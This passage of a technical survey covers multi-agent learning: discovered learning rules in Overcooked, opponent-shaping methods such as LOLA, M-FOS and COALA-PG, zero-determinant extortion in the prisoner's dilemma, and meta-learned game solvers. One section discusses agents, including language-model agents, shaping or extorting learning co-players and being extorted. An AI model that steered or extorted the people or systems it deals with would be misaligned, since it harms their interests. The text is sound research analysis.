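| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, ordinary self-play agents did almost as well with strangers as with their own partners in Cramped Room, the layout Luo and Li used. These agents learned with PPO, which is hand-designed, so hand-designed learning rules don't always lead to the collapse MAPPO showed there. Training length probably explains at least part of the difference. Fewer than half of MAPPO's episodes in Luo and Li's experiment produced even one soup, so those agents were still beginners. The strangers also differed, because all of Gessler and colleagues' agents came from the same training method and none followed a script.

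Varying the starting situations recovered much of the lost score in the three harder layouts, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents have seen enough situations. However, substantial gaps remained in two layouts, and Coordination Ring has a real convention that is easy to identify. Cooks can move around the ring in either direction, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that some of their self-play agents preferred clockwise and others anticlockwise.

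Conventions cause much more trouble when one agent has information that the other needs. In one OvercookedV2 layout, only one cook can see which recipe to make. It can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter. They averaged 154 with their own partners and -55 with strangers. Training from varied starting situations raised the score with strangers only to -17, and none of the four training methods tried came close to solving the new layouts with strangers. Luo and Li did not include a task like this in their main comparisons of Disco103 with strangers, so those comparisons don't show whether its supposed resistance to rigid conventions would hold here.

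Most researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing what agents train on, not their learning rule. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues trained one self-play agent on a very large variety of Overcooked kitchens. It did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen did. This fits Gessler and colleagues' findings, because new kitchens produce new situations.

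Zhang and colleagues then tried a task in which both agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners, since varied positions don't determine which goal to choose. Zhang and colleagues instead trained an agent in varied environments with frozen partners, saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. With new partners and new goal positions together, this agent scored about twice as much as those trained by Jha's method. In Overcooked, it also scored higher than five other methods when paired with 73 human participants. Part of its success came from also training it to predict the next state, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

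These results concern policies, whereas Disco103 is a rule for training policies. Still, the results suggest that adding more single-agent games to a rule's meta-training distribution may not prepare the rule for settings with partners.

### Partner-gradient blindness

Luo and Li trace Disco103's behaviour partly to a term missing from its meta-training. When a partner learns too, the meta-gradient has two parts:

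$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial F_{t+1}}\frac{dF_{t+1}}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial P_{t+1}}\frac{\partial P_{t+1}}{\partial F_t}\frac{dF_t}{d\eta}.$$

A learning rule affects an agent's return by changing the agent's own policy and by changing what its partner learns. In the example where two numbers should add up to 1, an agent that raises its number by 0.1 makes its partner's next number $0.1a$ lower than it would otherwise have been. A meta-gradient that treats the partner as fixed leaves out this second effect. Disco103's meta-training could not include it because there were no partners, and Luo and Li call the result *partner-gradient blindness*.

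The description is correct, but it can't explain why Disco103 and MAPPO behave differently, because MAPPO doesn't differentiate through its partner's learning either. Luo and Li confirmed in small, exactly solvable games that leaving out the second part changes the direction of the meta-gradient, as the formula implies. Their result doesn't show that the omission caused any of Disco103's failures.

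They also measured the feedback loop directly. They pushed the focal agent's action probabilities slightly in one of two opposite directions, let the partner learn from the result, and then let the focal agent resume learning. They compared this with runs in which they undid the partner's update, to see how much the partner's learning had magnified the push. The magnification was smaller for Disco103 than for MAPPO, by 0.23 times the size of the original push in wind flocking and 0.33 times in navigation. Disco103 therefore reacted less to small changes in its partner, even though it depended more on a coupled partner during short wind-flocking runs. The measurement also did not improve forecasts of how well agents would later do with strangers, so its connection with the main results is unclear.

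Another proposed cause is that one of Disco103's vectors of 600 predictions became almost uniform, and so nearly uninformative, when partners kept changing. The published entropy of 8.485 can't be right as described, because the maximum for 600 outcomes is $\ln 600$, about 6.40. Removing the extra training loss for these predictions made the policy settle on a narrow range of actions too early, so the loss appears useful even if the predictions contain little information.

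It is hard to isolate a cause because Disco103 and MAPPO differ in their networks and how they reuse old experience, as well as in their learning rules. Luo and Li ruled out one simple explanation by trying nine combinations of learning rate and exploration settings, which made almost no difference to Disco103. The comparison between OPEN and MAPPO is cleaner, since only the optimiser changes. But Disco103 is the only fully discovered rule in the main comparisons, so its weaknesses may not be typical of other discovered rules. It is also unknown how any of these methods would behave in larger teams.

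### Meta-training the rule with a learning partner

The obvious remedy is to continue Disco103's meta-training with partners present. Luo and Li did this with 24 copies of the rule, half with coupled partners and half with decoupled ones, and gave each copy 512 outer updates. They then froze the adapted rules and used them to train new agents.

None of the adapted rules improved on the original overall. In navigation, new agents trained by the original rule with a coupled partner gained 0.100 with strangers, compared with 0.039 for rules adapted with coupled partners and 0.011 for rules adapted with decoupled partners. In Overcooked, the corresponding figures were 0.375, -0.365 and 0.206, with wide uncertainty. Luo and Li emphasise that agents trained by rules adapted with decoupled partners gained 1.39 with the scripted cooks. Agents trained by the original rule gained 2.38 on average, though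 their results varied much more.

One short lifetime may not be enough for a rule to learn how to guide agents from the beginning, so Luo and Li adapted another 48 rules over four lifetimes, with new agents in each. Some versions ran coupled and decoupled partners side by side so that the outer loop could compare them. The rules' parameters changed substantially from the original, but Luo and Li do not report how well new agents learn with them. Each rule had about 1.4 million steps of extra experience, compared with 34 billion for the discovery of Disco57, so even a poor result would be weak evidence about what full-scale meta-training with partners could achieve.

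## Learning rules that take other learners into account

In Overcooked, whatever helps one cook also helps the other. In many other games, the players' rewards differ but don't add up to zero, and players who each learn only to increase their own reward can all end up worse off than necessary. Several research groups have built learning rules that account for an agent's effect on what its co-players learn, mostly for such games.

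The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs in the version from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | -1 | -3 |
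| Player defects | 0 | -2 |

A player scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Both players then get -2, but each would get -1 if both cooperated.

In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Two such players cooperate forever, and if future rounds matter enough, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many others. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of getting learners to a good equilibrium. Exploitability can't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones, because it is zero at all of them.

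### Why naive learners end up defecting

A *naive learner* improves its own return and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose its co-player cooperates with probability $c$ after the learner cooperates and with probability $d$ after the learner defects. The co-player's cooperation adds 2 to the learner's payoff in any round, so cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and adds $2\gamma(c-d)$ in the next round, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the value Foerster and colleagues use, cooperating increases the learner's return only if $c - d$ is above 0.52.

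If $c$ and $d$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens only about 11% of the time. A naive learner therefore gains by defecting more against most untrained co-players. A co-player that learns in the same way also gains by defecting more, and once both always defect, neither can do better by changing alone.

Foerster and colleagues confirmed this with policies made of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners finished with an average of -1.98 per round.

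### Differentiating through the co-player's next update

Foerster and colleagues' own rule is called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two players' parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. A naive learner increases $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent increases the return it would get after its co-player's next naive update:

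$$V_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the co-player's step size, and $\nabla_2$ is the gradient with respect to the co-player's parameters. For a small update, the return is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\, \nabla_2 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The co-player's update $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because what the co-player should do differently depends on how player 1 behaves. Differentiating through that dependence gives player 1's update, with its own step size $\delta$:

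$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\, \nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2.$$

The first term is the naive update. In the second, $\nabla_2 V_1$ measures how changes in the co-player would affect player 1's return, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ measures how player 1 affects the direction in which the co-player learns. The second term therefore moves player 1 towards behaviour that leads the co-player to learn in ways that benefit player 1. Acting to influence how a co-player learns is called *shaping*. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can shape its co-player by making its own cooperation depend more on the co-player's, which gives the co-player a reason to cooperate.

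A game with one number per player shows the difference. Player 1 controls $x$ and receives $xy$, while player 2 controls $y$ and receives $-xy$. The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. With a step size of 0.5, naive learning gives

$$x' = x + 0.5y, \qquad y' = y - 0.5x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.25 at each update, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.118. The players spiral away from the equilibrium. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) used this game in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* to show that naive learning can fail at any step size.

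Under LOLA with both step sizes at 0.5, the shaping term for player 1 is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times x \times (-1) = -0.25x$. By the same calculation, player 2's is $-0.25y$. The updates become

$$x' = 0.75x + 0.5y, \qquad y' = 0.75y - 0.5x,$$

and the distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.901$. Starting at a distance of 1, naive learners are about 9.3 from the equilibrium after 20 updates, and LOLA agents about 0.13. A large $x$ gives player 2 a strong reason to push $y$ down, and the shaping term makes player 1 reduce $x$ before that happens. It doesn't work at every step size, since the players spiral outwards again above 1.

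Foerster and colleagues left out the part of the derivative that arises because $\nabla_2 V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$. Letcher and colleagues kept that part, which would reduce the factor to 0.707 in this example.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06 per round and mostly played something close to tit-for-tat. They also cooperated in the Coin Game, where two agents with deep networks collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the co-player's parameters from its behaviour.

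### What happens when both players use LOLA

The LOLA formula requires the co-player's parameters and payoffs, or estimates of them, and accounts for only the co-player's next update. It also assumes that the co-player is a naive learner. If both players use LOLA, this assumption is false for both, and each tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other's attempt to do the same.

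Letcher and colleagues illustrated the danger with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem. They push with forces $x$ and $y$, and their payoffs are $2x - (x+y)^2$ and $2y - (x+y)^2$. Each likes to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't cancel. Naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and both get 0 if they push equally. With the LOLA update above and step sizes of 0.1, each pushes harder to make the other give way, so they settle at $x + y = 1.25$, where equal pushes give both about -0.31. Letcher and colleagues proved that, at any step size, LOLA can only converge to results that are worse for both riders.

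The loss can be much larger in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) paired two LOLA agents in this game, and the agents averaged -85.96.

One remedy is to limit the shaping, as in Letcher and colleagues' Stable Opponent Shaping, which reduces the shaping term whenever it would interfere with convergence. It still matched LOLA at learning tit-for-tat. Another remedy is to make the players' assumptions about each other consistent. An agent could assume that its co-player uses LOLA, or that its co-player assumes the same about it, and so on, but the resulting sequence of updates doesn't always converge. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) instead trains two neural networks to produce the players' updates,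 so that each network's update is the correct LOLA-style response to the other's.

COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma its total payoff was close to the best possible, although it did not find tit-for-tat. Researchers had suspected that LOLA moves players away from good resting points, as in the tandem game, because it is inconsistent. Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent rules can do this, so shaping itself must be at least part of the cause.

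### Shaping as an outer-loop problem

Shaping becomes meta-learning when an agent looks further ahead than its co-player's next update. The co-player's learning is then part of the task, and the outer loop scores the agent over many of the co-player's updates.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced Meta-MAPG in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Like MAML, it looks for a good starting policy. Its meta-gradient has three parts, which account for the starting policy's effect on the first games, on what the agent learns from them, and on what the co-player learns. An earlier method, Meta-PG, had only the first two.

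The $xy$ game shows why the third part can be essential. Let $y$ start at 1, let both players make one naive update with a step size of 0.5, and score player 1 on its payoff afterwards:

$$(x + 0.5)(1 - 0.5x).$$

Starting at $x = 0$ gives a payoff of 0.5, and the best start, $x = 0.75$, gives about 0.78. An outer loop without the third part treats the second factor as fixed. It keeps raising $x$ as long as that factor is positive and stops at $x = 2$, where the payoff is zero, which is worse than where it began. In an experiment on this game, Kim and colleagues likewise found that Meta-PG got worse during meta-training, while Meta-MAPG improved steadily.

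Meta-MAPG also learned to accept early losses for later gains. In rock-paper-scissors, its agent lost slightly during the first two stages of a co-player's learning and won much more later. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated at first and then took advantage of a co-player that was learning to cooperate. It earned a total reward of 13.77 in that game, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. The third part made little difference in a robot task where both agents had the same reward, because the co-player was already learning to help them both. Leaving out the third part may therefore do less harm in teams than in games with conflicting interests.

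*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) proposes that Meta-MAPG's meta-gradient might also steer the players into the *basin* of a good equilibrium, meaning the set of starting points from which ordinary learning reaches that equilibrium.

Meta-MAPG is hard to extend over long periods because it has to estimate derivatives through both players' learning. According to Lu and colleagues, it could handle only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma. Their alternative, M-FOS, treats the co-player's learning as a black box. It plays a *meta-game* in which each step is a whole ordinary game. After each game, the co-player learns by its own rule, and M-FOS chooses its next policy. The outer loop uses a standard search method, either PPO or a genetic algorithm, to maximise M-FOS's total return over 100 of these steps.

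The table gives average scores per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

| First player and second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | -1.98 | -1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | -1.30 | -1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | -1.09 | -1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 |

M-FOS first rewarded the naive learner for cooperating, then switched back and forth between policies faster than the naive learner could adapt. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least -2.

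The result against LOLA is important because Foerster and colleagues had found little to gain by exploiting a LOLA agent. In their test, an agent that differentiated through a LOLA update scored -1.17 against LOLA, worse than the -1.04 that LOLA scored against itself. M-FOS's success shows that LOLA can be exploited, but M-FOS managed it only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO, M-FOS got almost the same score as LOLA, about -1.02.

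### How extortion works

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that always played close to the best reply to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS could not exploit such an opponent by switching policies quickly. It instead came close to a *zero-determinant extortion* strategy, a kind that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered mathematically in 2012.

A simple version cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects. Suppose the co-player cooperates in a fraction $c$ of rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in a fraction $5c/7$. Each player gains 2 whenever the other cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so compared with mutual defection the gains per round are

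$$\text{co-player: } 2\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}c - c = \tfrac{3}{7}c, \qquad \text{extortioner: } 2c - \tfrac{5}{7}c = \tfrac{9}{7}c.$$

The co-player earns more by cooperating more, so a naive learner will raise $c$ to 1. It then scores about -1.57 per round, and the extortioner scores about -0.71. Whatever the co-player does, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the co-player's. The naive learner does better than under mutual defection, but worse than it would with a fair partner.

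The same arithmetic suggests that when two extortioners meet and both keep learning, each has a reason to cooperate more often. Each faces a partner that returns cooperation 5/7 of the time, so cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but raises it by about $2 \times 5/7 \approx 1.43$ in return. M-FOS agents did learn to cooperate with each other, mostly by something close to tit-for-tat, but Lu and colleagues had to train them against naive learners first and gradually replace those with other M-FOS agents.

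### One long episode and the minibatch correction

M-FOS has one network that chooses how to play and another that plays. *Shaper*, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), has a single policy with a memory that covers many games. Its training uses evolution strategies, which learn from only one number per long run. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of policy with ordinary policy gradients in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and called their method COALA-PG.

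As in RL², the agent changes only its memory during a long episode of many games, while the co-player updates its policy after each game. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a long episode had 20 games of 10 rounds, so the agent could see how its behaviour in one game affected the co-player in later ones. In the outer loop, a naive co-player that learns by a fixed rule is part of the environment, so the usual theory of single-agent reinforcement learning applies again.

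There is one complication. Reinforcement learning from a single game is too noisy, so practical learners play a *minibatch* of games in parallel and update on the average. If the minibatch contains $B$ games, an action in one of them has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the co-player's update, but that update then affects all $B$ games that follow. Meulemans and colleagues derived the credit that an action in game $b$ should receive:

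$$\frac{1}{B}\, G^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} G^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}.$$

$G^{\,b}_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's return in the rest of the current game, and $G^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}$ is its return in all later games at position $b'$ of the minibatch. The gradient sums the contributions from all $B$ games. Averaging them would make the shaping signal vanish as the minibatch grew.

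Suppose there are 16 parallel games, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Defecting once gains the agent 1 in the current game, but through the co-player's update it lowers the later return by 0.2 in each of the 16 games. The effect on the average return is $1/16 - 0.2$, or about -0.14, so defecting is a mistake. M-FOS's formula omits the first $1/B$ (here $1/16$), so it would assign the action a value of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and encourage more defection.

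Meulemans and colleagues used the same recurrent network to compare the two formulas and an ordinary policy gradient that ignores the parallel games. COALA-PG's agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, while the other two methods led to defection. This is consistent with the cooperation Lu and colleagues reported, because they had calculated returns exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games.

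The team also tested a harder game, CleanUp-lite, played on a five-by-four grid. Agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. An agent can clean the river, leave the cleaning to the other agent, or zap the other agent to freeze it for five steps. COALA-PG's agents earned more than those trained by the other two methods, zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly. Against naive learners, they left more of the cleaning to their co-players. The naive learners still earned more with them than with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping.

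### Why cooperation needed naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues found that COALA-PG agents cooperated only if they also trained with naive learners, which made up three-quarters of their co-players in the prisoner's dilemma. Without the naive learners, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

They explain this as a balance of two pressures. The first is toward extortion. An agent that always defects can gain by rewarding a naive learner for cooperating, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in a mixed group. The second is toward cooperation, and it comes from the other long-memory agents. Their weights stay fixed throughout a long episode, so an agent can't change their learned policies during it, and the best response to an extortionate one is to cooperate more. Training against both kinds of co-player produces agents that extort naive learners and cooperate with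 each other.

The same account explains why LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they predicted only a few of the co-player's naive updates but earned much less when they predicted 20, even though looking further ahead should make shaping more effective. After a few predicted updates, the imagined co-player still resembles the real LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. After 20, it no longer does, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues supported this explanation by fixing one of the resulting policies and pairing it with a new naive learner, which it extorted. Adding back some of the naive gradient also improved the LOLA agents' results.

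### Co-players that learn in context

COALA-PG still needs two kinds of agent, one that updates its weights often and one that does so rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are recurrent networks that play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and remember the whole game. They play half of their training games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating. An agent isn't told which kind of co-player it has, so it must infer this from the co-player's moves.

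Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and raises the probability of actions that turn out well. It then retrains the network on the resulting games. Agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate.

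Separate experiments followed the process in stages:

1. The researchers trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its co-player and move towards the best reply within a single game, with its weights unchanged.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that adapts to whatever its partner does can be led into unfair cooperation, just as a naive learner can.
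3. They paired two of these extortioners and let both continue learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

In the mixed training, each agent therefore acts as a fast learner within a game and as a slow, shaping learner across games.

Either of two changes to the mixed training brought back mutual defection with both algorithms. The first gave each agent its co-player's identity at the start, as the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that the co-player was another learner. The agent then had no need to adapt during the game, so its partner had no adaptation to exploit through extortion. The second removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only with other learners. For PPI, this also changed the games used to pretrain the network, which may have contributed to the result. A2C has no pretraining, so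 its return to defection is clearer evidence that removing the fixed strategies was the cause.

The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. In the second stage, the A2C extortioner had received a reward of about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for PPI's extortioner and 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner's behaviour was irregular and may have exploited quirks of its particular opponent.

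All of this evidence comes from very small systems. Weis and colleagues used networks with 128 units and tested only the prisoner's dilemma. COALA-PG's networks had a single recurrent layer of width 32, and its main results come from five runs per method. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch to be worth shaping, so the researchers gave them a head start.

The fixed length of Weis and colleagues' games could also be a problem for more capable agents. Defecting in round 100, the last round, carries no penalty, so two players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues say that their networks are small enough to behave roughly as if the game had no end, but a larger model might learn to count the rounds.

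### Extortion as a risk for deployed agents

Cooperation in these experiments depends on both players being able to shape each other's learning and continuing to learn themselves. If only one keeps learning, the other can take most of the gains. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommendation systems or any other system trained on real-world data. They present this as an opportunity, but it is also a risk. A company that regularly retrains a pricing system on its dealings with a competitor gives that competitor a way to influence what the system learns.

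The victim may have trouble noticing the extortion, because its own return improves at every step. It could resist by refusing unfair terms and accepting a loss for a while, which would give an extortioner that is still learning a reason to offer better ones. If the extortioner cannot change, refusing only lowers both players' returns, so being unable to adapt gives a player a bargaining advantage.

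Language-model agents already adapt in context and have seen many kinds of behaviour in training. Weis and colleagues therefore hope that ordinary reinforcement learning with varied co-players could teach such agents to cooperate. But by the same reasoning, an existing model that adjusts to its partner during a negotiation may be open to extortion. Weis and colleagues did not test a language model, so their experiments don't settle either point.

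Other researchers have begun to apply shaping directly to language models. Weis and colleagues cite two papers from 2025, one from each family described above. They group *Opponent shaping in LLM agents*, by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, with M-FOS and COALA-PG, which train over a period that covers several of the co-player's updates. They group *Learning robust social strategies with large language models*, by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, with LOLA, whose descendants model the co-player's update explicitly.

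Both approaches become harder to use at this scale. The first has to fine-tune the co-player repeatedly within every long episode. The second has to estimate how the co-player will learn, which is difficult when another company controls the model. Shaping a language model through its context avoids both problems, because the co-player learns during the conversation. This makes it the easiest form of shaping to study, and probably also the easiest to misuse.

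## Discovering algorithms that solve competitive games

Two-player zero-sum games rule out cooperation and extortion, and they are easier for an outer loop to score. A player receives the same payoff in every equilibrium, so there is no need to select among equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that payoff against any opponent. The outer loop can therefore score a strategy by its exploitability, which reaches its minimum of zero at equilibrium.

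The learner here is a *solver*, a program that takes the rules of a game and repeatedly adjusts strategies for both sides. The outer loop runs candidate solvers on several games for a fixed number of steps and keeps the changes that lower exploitability. Calculating exploitability involves finding the opponent that does best against a strategy, so the outer loop doesn't need a separate set of test opponents. In a small game, a program can find this opponent exactly by working through every possible course of play.

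### Regret matching

The *regret* for an action is how much more a player would have earned by taking that action than by following the strategy the player used. If $x_a$ is the reward for action $a$ in one round and $\sigma_b$ is the probability of action $b$, the regret is

$$r_a = x_a - \sum_b \sigma_b x_b.$$

*Regret matching*, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, adds up each action's regret over all the rounds so far to get a total $R_a$. The player then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring any that are negative:

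$$\sigma_a = \frac{\max(R_a, 0)}{\sum_b \max(R_b, 0)}.$$

Suppose a player starts rock-paper-scissors with equal probabilities, and the opponent throws rock. The player's expected payoff is 0, while paper would have earned 1 and scissors -1. Only paper has positive regret, so the player throws paper in the second round. The opponent throws scissors, and the player loses 1. Rock would have won, an improvement of 2, and scissors would have drawn, an improvement of 1.

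| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Regret from round 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability in round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When both players use this rule, their strategies may keep circling, but the averages of those strategies approach an equilibrium. Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s largest total regret after $T$ rounds. Then $R_1/T$ is the extra payoff that player 1 could have had, on average, from the best fixed action against player 2's average strategy. The same holds for player 2. In the sum of the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel out, because the game is zero-sum. What remains is the total exploitability of the two average strategies:

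$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}.$$

Under regret matching, total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the worst case, reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In poker, a player makes many decisions in one game and can't see the opponent's cards. All the situations that look the same to a player form one *information set*, and the player must use the same strategy throughout it. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), from 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to that set. If that probability is 0.1, a regret of 2 counts as 0.2. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, so a player can learn how to act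 in situations that its current strategy avoids. The regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so CFR can keep it low by keeping each of them low.

Researchers have since produced many variants by hand. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Discounted CFR (DCFR) gradually forgets old regrets. Predictive versions add a guess about the next regret before choosing a strategy. *Learning not to Regret* (Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues, 2023) points out that CFR+ needed only 1,579 iterations to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, far fewer than its worst-case bound suggests. The paper also cites evidence that the best settings for DCFR vary between games. The theory therefore leaves plenty of room for an outer loop to find a faster solver for a particular kind of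 game.

### Growing a population of strategies

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), from 2017, take a different approach. Each player keeps a population of strategies, and the solver repeats three steps:

1. It plays the strategies against one another and records the payoffs in a table.
2. It uses the table to choose a mix of the strategies, with a probability for each.
3. It trains a best reply to the opponent's mix and adds the reply to the population.

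If the population contains only rock, the first best reply is paper. In a game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next reply is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium mix is one third each and no further reply helps. If the second step had instead given rock and paper equal weight, the best reply would have been paper again and the population would have gained nothing. Training only against the newest strategy would cycle through the three forever. The rule that chooses the mix, the *meta-strategy solver*, therefore strongly affects how quickly the population improves.

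### Learning which opponents to train against

*Neural Auto-Curricula* (Feng, Slumbers et al., 2021) replaced this hand-designed choice with a neural network $f_\eta$ that maps the payoff table $M_t$ to the mix $\pi_t = f_\eta(M_t)$. A standard optimiser or reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the next strategy $\phi_{t+1}$ against that mix. After $T$ additions to the population $\Phi$, the outer loop computes the exploitability $E$ of the final mix and adjusts $\eta$ to lower $E$.

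The network affects this score in three ways:

$$\frac{dE}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial \phi_{T+1}}\frac{d\phi_{T+1}}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial \pi_T}\frac{d\pi_T}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial \Phi_T}\frac{d\Phi_T}{d\eta}.$$

The first term concerns the opponent that measures exploitability, since its training depends on the mix it faces. The second is the direct effect of the final mix. The third covers everything the network did earlier, because each strategy in the population was once a best reply to a mix the network chose:

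$$\frac{d\phi_{t+1}}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial \phi_{t+1}}{\partial \pi_t}\frac{d\pi_t}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial \phi_{t+1}}{\partial \Phi_t}\frac{d\Phi_t}{d\eta}.$$

The population $\Phi_t$ contains earlier best replies, so the program has to apply this formula recursively, back to the first reply. If each of 20 replies takes 100 gradient steps, the full meta-gradient passes through 2,000 steps and needs second derivatives at each. The meta-gradient can also explode or vanish.

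Feng and colleagues tried several ways of making this less computationally demanding. One was truncation, with a window measured in population updates. In a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, looking back over several updates gave lower exploitability than ignoring the effect on earlier replies. Another was a formula that needs only the endpoint of each best reply's training, but it requires the reply to be optimal and had little success with reinforcement learning. For poker, they used a third method, evolution strategies, which needs only the final exploitability.

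Across five kinds of game, the learned rule did at least as well as the best hand-designed PSRO variant in most cases and slightly worse in one, a repeated coin-matching game. It helped most when best replies were approximate. The usual PSRO argument for training against an equilibrium mix assumes exact replies, whereas the outer loop is trained on the results of the imperfect replies the solver produces. In the continuous rock-paper-scissors game, the learned rule reached all the good regions of strategy space, while ordinary PSRO stopped exploring after finding some of them.

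The clearest test of transfer was from Kuhn poker to Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a three-card deck and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker has six cards, a shared card and a second round of betting, which raises the number of deterministic strategies from $2^{12}$ to $3^{936}$. Without further meta-training, the network meta-trained on Kuhn poker reached lower exploitability in Leduc poker than the PSRO variants did, with both exact and approximate best responses.

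This is less surprising than the difference in size suggests, because the network's only input is a table of payoffs, with no cards or bets. The table grows with the population, not with the game. The two games also have a similar structure, as Feng and colleagues note.

### A neural predictor inside regret matching

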